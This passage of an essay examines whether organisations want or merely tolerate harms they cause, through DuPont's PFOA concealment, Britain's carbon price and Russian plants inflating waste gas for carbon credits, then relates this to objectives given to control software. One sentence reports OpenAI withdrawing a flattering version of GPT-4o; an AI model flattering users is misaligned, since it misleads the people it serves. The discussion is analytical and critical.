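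Nobody knows how likely the executives thought they were to be caught. Shapira and Zingales argue that the probability was below 19%, because DuPont paid only after four unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case, DuPont staff wrote unguarded emails, a court in West Virginia recognised a new kind of claim, and the residents' lawyers spent settlement money on a huge health study. Even if each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was only about 6%. This argument is weak because there may have been other ways for DuPont to be caught. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the EPA offered reduced penalties to companies that admitted having withheld information about chemical risks. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined, so a company in 1984 had good reason to think it could keep such information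 to itself.

The calculation also assumes that an incinerator would have spared DuPont every penalty, although the company had already been releasing PFOA for more than thirty years. If an incinerator would have prevented only some of the penalties, the break-even probability was above 19%, which strengthens the case that polluting was profitable. Counting damage to DuPont's reputation, which the 19% figure leaves out, would lower the break-even probability.

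It is less clear what the executives foresaw than what sums were involved. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm people. The memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low exposure was not a health hazard, although it omitted key details. It reported that employees' exposure was within the company's limits but contained no such assurance about the people drinking the water. Yet in 1981 the company had monitored seven babies of women who worked with PFOA, found that two had birth defects, and moved its female workers out of the unit. In 1991 executives refused to pay for a study of PFOA's effects and decided to "do the study after we are sued". They seem to have foreseen a serious risk, tolerated it and preferred not to measure it, which probably falls short of oblique intent.

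The pollution was still a side effect, because DuPont would have earned just as much from Teflon if someone had captured the PFOA for free. But DuPont concealed information about the chemical to protect its profits, much as fossil fuel companies, in Russell's account, campaigned for the freedom to burn carbon. An in-house lawyer held workshops on how to avoid leaving written records about PFOA's effects, and the company reported the chemical to regulators under several different names.

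DuPont also lobbied over and helped to shape the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which treated chemicals already in use as safe unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk. That evidence would usually have to come from the companies themselves. Much later, the state official who had signed an agreement with DuPont over PFOA joined the consulting firm that DuPont had hired to carry it out. The prospect of such a job may give a regulator a reason to be lenient, though Shapira and Zingales note that it may also make some regulators work harder.

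This history partly supports both sides of the 2019 debate. LeCun's remedy eventually worked, since the courts made DuPont pay and the company stopped using PFOA. But it took decades, partly because DuPont was powerful enough to shape the law and control the evidence, as Russell's qualification suggests. Changing the company's objective might not have been quicker. Shapira and Zingales consider letting shareholders vote on such decisions, since many people would rather not profit from poisoning their neighbours. They doubt that a vote would have helped in 1984, because one large shareholder had too much money at stake and the executives would probably not have told the other shareholders what they knew.

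Coase's solution, bargaining between the parties, was not available either, because the residents didn't know the chemical was in their water. DuPont's case cannot show how common such decisions are. Shapira and Zingales chose it because a respected company with a long-term outlook seemed among the least likely to behave this way.

### Britain's carbon price

In 2013 Britain introduced the Carbon Price Support, a carbon tax on its power sector. According to Leroutier (2021), the rate rose from €5.9 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2013 to €26 in 2017. Between 2012 and 2017, coal's share of electricity generation fell from 40% to 7%, and the power sector's emissions fell by 57%.

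Some of that fall might have happened anyway. *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation* (Leroutier, 2022) therefore compares Britain with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other countries used to estimate what would have happened without the tax. From 2013 to 2017, British emissions averaged 20% to 26% below those of the mixture. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 26% and attributed at least 80% of it to the tax, after allowing for other British policies that might have contributed.

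The effect may not be the same everywhere. Misum, a research centre at the Stockholm School of Economics, lists conditions that would help another country repeat it. The country needs enough idle gas plants to replace coal. If it trades a lot of electricity with its neighbours, they may need a carbon price too, because otherwise it could import power from plants that don't pay the tax. Strict environmental rules also help, because they make coal less competitive before any tax applies.

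British generators, like the dispatcher, cut emissions when the carbon price was high enough. They did not have to start caring about the climate, because cutting emissions had become a way to cut costs. Their response also suggests that they had not valued the earlier emissions for their own sake, since a company that did would have been willing to pay something to keep them.

This is the best evidence here for LeCun's view that governments can correct an organisation's objective from outside. It may not carry over to harms that are harder to measure. A tax office can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, but it has no comparable way to measure how much a social media feed has changed its users' opinions.

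### Waste gas that earned credits

Governments can also pay companies to cut emissions, which can create an incentive that a tax does not. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, industrial plants could earn carbon credits by destroying waste gases instead of releasing them, then sell the credits to buyers, who had to cut their own emissions by less. Two of these gases, HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), trap so much heat that a plant received thousands of credits for each tonne it destroyed.

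Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant spends $5,000 to destroy a tonne of waste gas and receives 10,000 credits worth $5 each, for a profit of $45,000. If its main process yields 20 tonnes of the gas a year, the plant makes $900,000 by destroying it. If the operators run the process less cleanly and it yields 40 tonnes, the plant makes $1.8 million.

*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined whether plants in Russia had responded to this incentive. The study covered four factories, according to *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015). It found a dramatic increase in waste gas at two plants, one owned by KCKK Polymer and one by HaloPolymer, between 2008, when the credits began, and 2013, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased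 Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Schneider estimated the excess credits from four Russian plants at 28 to 33 million since 2011, each representing a tonne of carbon dioxide.

A plant that makes more of its main product will normally make more waste too, so a rise in waste gas proves little by itself. However, Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that output of the main product did not rise correspondingly, and that the credits could be worth more than the main product cost to make. A firm could therefore profit from running the plant for its waste.

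An earlier study, *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011), comes closer to a direct test. It examined plants in a related scheme for developing countries, the Clean Development Mechanism. The plants made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. If the gas had been an unavoidable by-product, the availability of credits should not have affected how much they made. Other conditions may also have changed between the periods, but the pattern is what one would expect if plants were making the gas to earn credits.

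So the extra waste gas had become a means of earning credits, which the plants received for destroying it. The damage to the climate came later, when buyers used those credits to justify emissions of their own. It was a side effect, because a plant that had sold its credits gained nothing from what the buyers did with them. Schneider told Climate Home News (*Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*) that the plants' conduct amounted to "damaging the climate for profit", which is fair as a moral judgement even though the plants did not profit from the damage itself.

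Regulators' incentives may have contributed. Climate Home News reports that national governments oversaw 97% of the projects in the scheme that covered Russia. A government that approved too many credits brought money to its own industries, while the harm spread across the world. Yeo reports an estimate that the whole scheme, not just the waste gas plants, may have raised emissions by 600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Climate Home News also reports that many projects were already under way before their developers saw a chance to claim credits.

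In 2011, Schneider proposed a strict benchmark for the amount of waste gas that could earn credits. In the invented example, with a limit of 20 tonnes, the plant would still earn credits for destroying its normal waste but no extra credits for making more.

### From a company's motives to its software

Suppose a control program had run the process at one of these plants. If the engineers had told it to maximise revenue, including the credits, it would have made extra waste gas as a means to revenue. If they had told it to keep waste at 4% of output, that level of waste would have been its goal, and it would have needed no information about credits. The company's motive would have been the same in both cases. If the credits then ended, the revenue-maximising program would stop making extra gas as soon as it received the new prices, while the other would continue until someone changed its target.

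A system therefore does not automatically share the motive of the company that builds it. Even when a company is known to profit from a harm, someone still has to find out whether its program has any information about that harm and whether the harm affects the program's score. Inferring a company's motive from its program is just as unreliable, since the dispatcher's code did not show what the grid company wanted.

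The company's incentives matter more for explaining why the harm continues. When Mark, in the example from Korinek and Balwit, discovers that his program increases polarisation, the program does not change, and polarisation is still a side effect. But the company, which had not foreseen the harm, now tolerates it. More research into the program would not remove the harm, because Mark already knows about it and could change the objective if he wanted to.

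When a company has not foreseen a harm, telling it about the harm may be enough, provided the remedy is cheap. OpenAI quickly withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, which suggests that it had underestimated the problem rather than accepted it. DuPont's executives already knew in 1984 that PFOA was persistent and toxic, so telling them would have achieved little, but a faster or more certain penalty might have changed their decision. At the Russian plants, the company wanted the waste gas, so the obvious remedy was to stop paying for the extra gas.

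These categories can overlap within one company. DuPont's doctors and lawyers wanted to stop using PFOA while its business heads wanted to continue, so "the company tolerated the harm" describes the decision better than it describes the views of the people involved. A company can also begin by tolerating a harm and later come to depend on it. If a social network found that angry users returned more often, and then rewarded its engineers for how often users returned, it would have a reason to keep users angry even if it had never planned to anger them.

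To look for evidence of whether a company wants a harm it causes or merely tolerates it, outsiders could offer a remedy that costs the company nothing. A company that merely tolerates the harm should accept, because it gains nothing from the harm. Refusal would suggest the company has some use for the harm, though it might also mean its managers don't believe the remedy is free.
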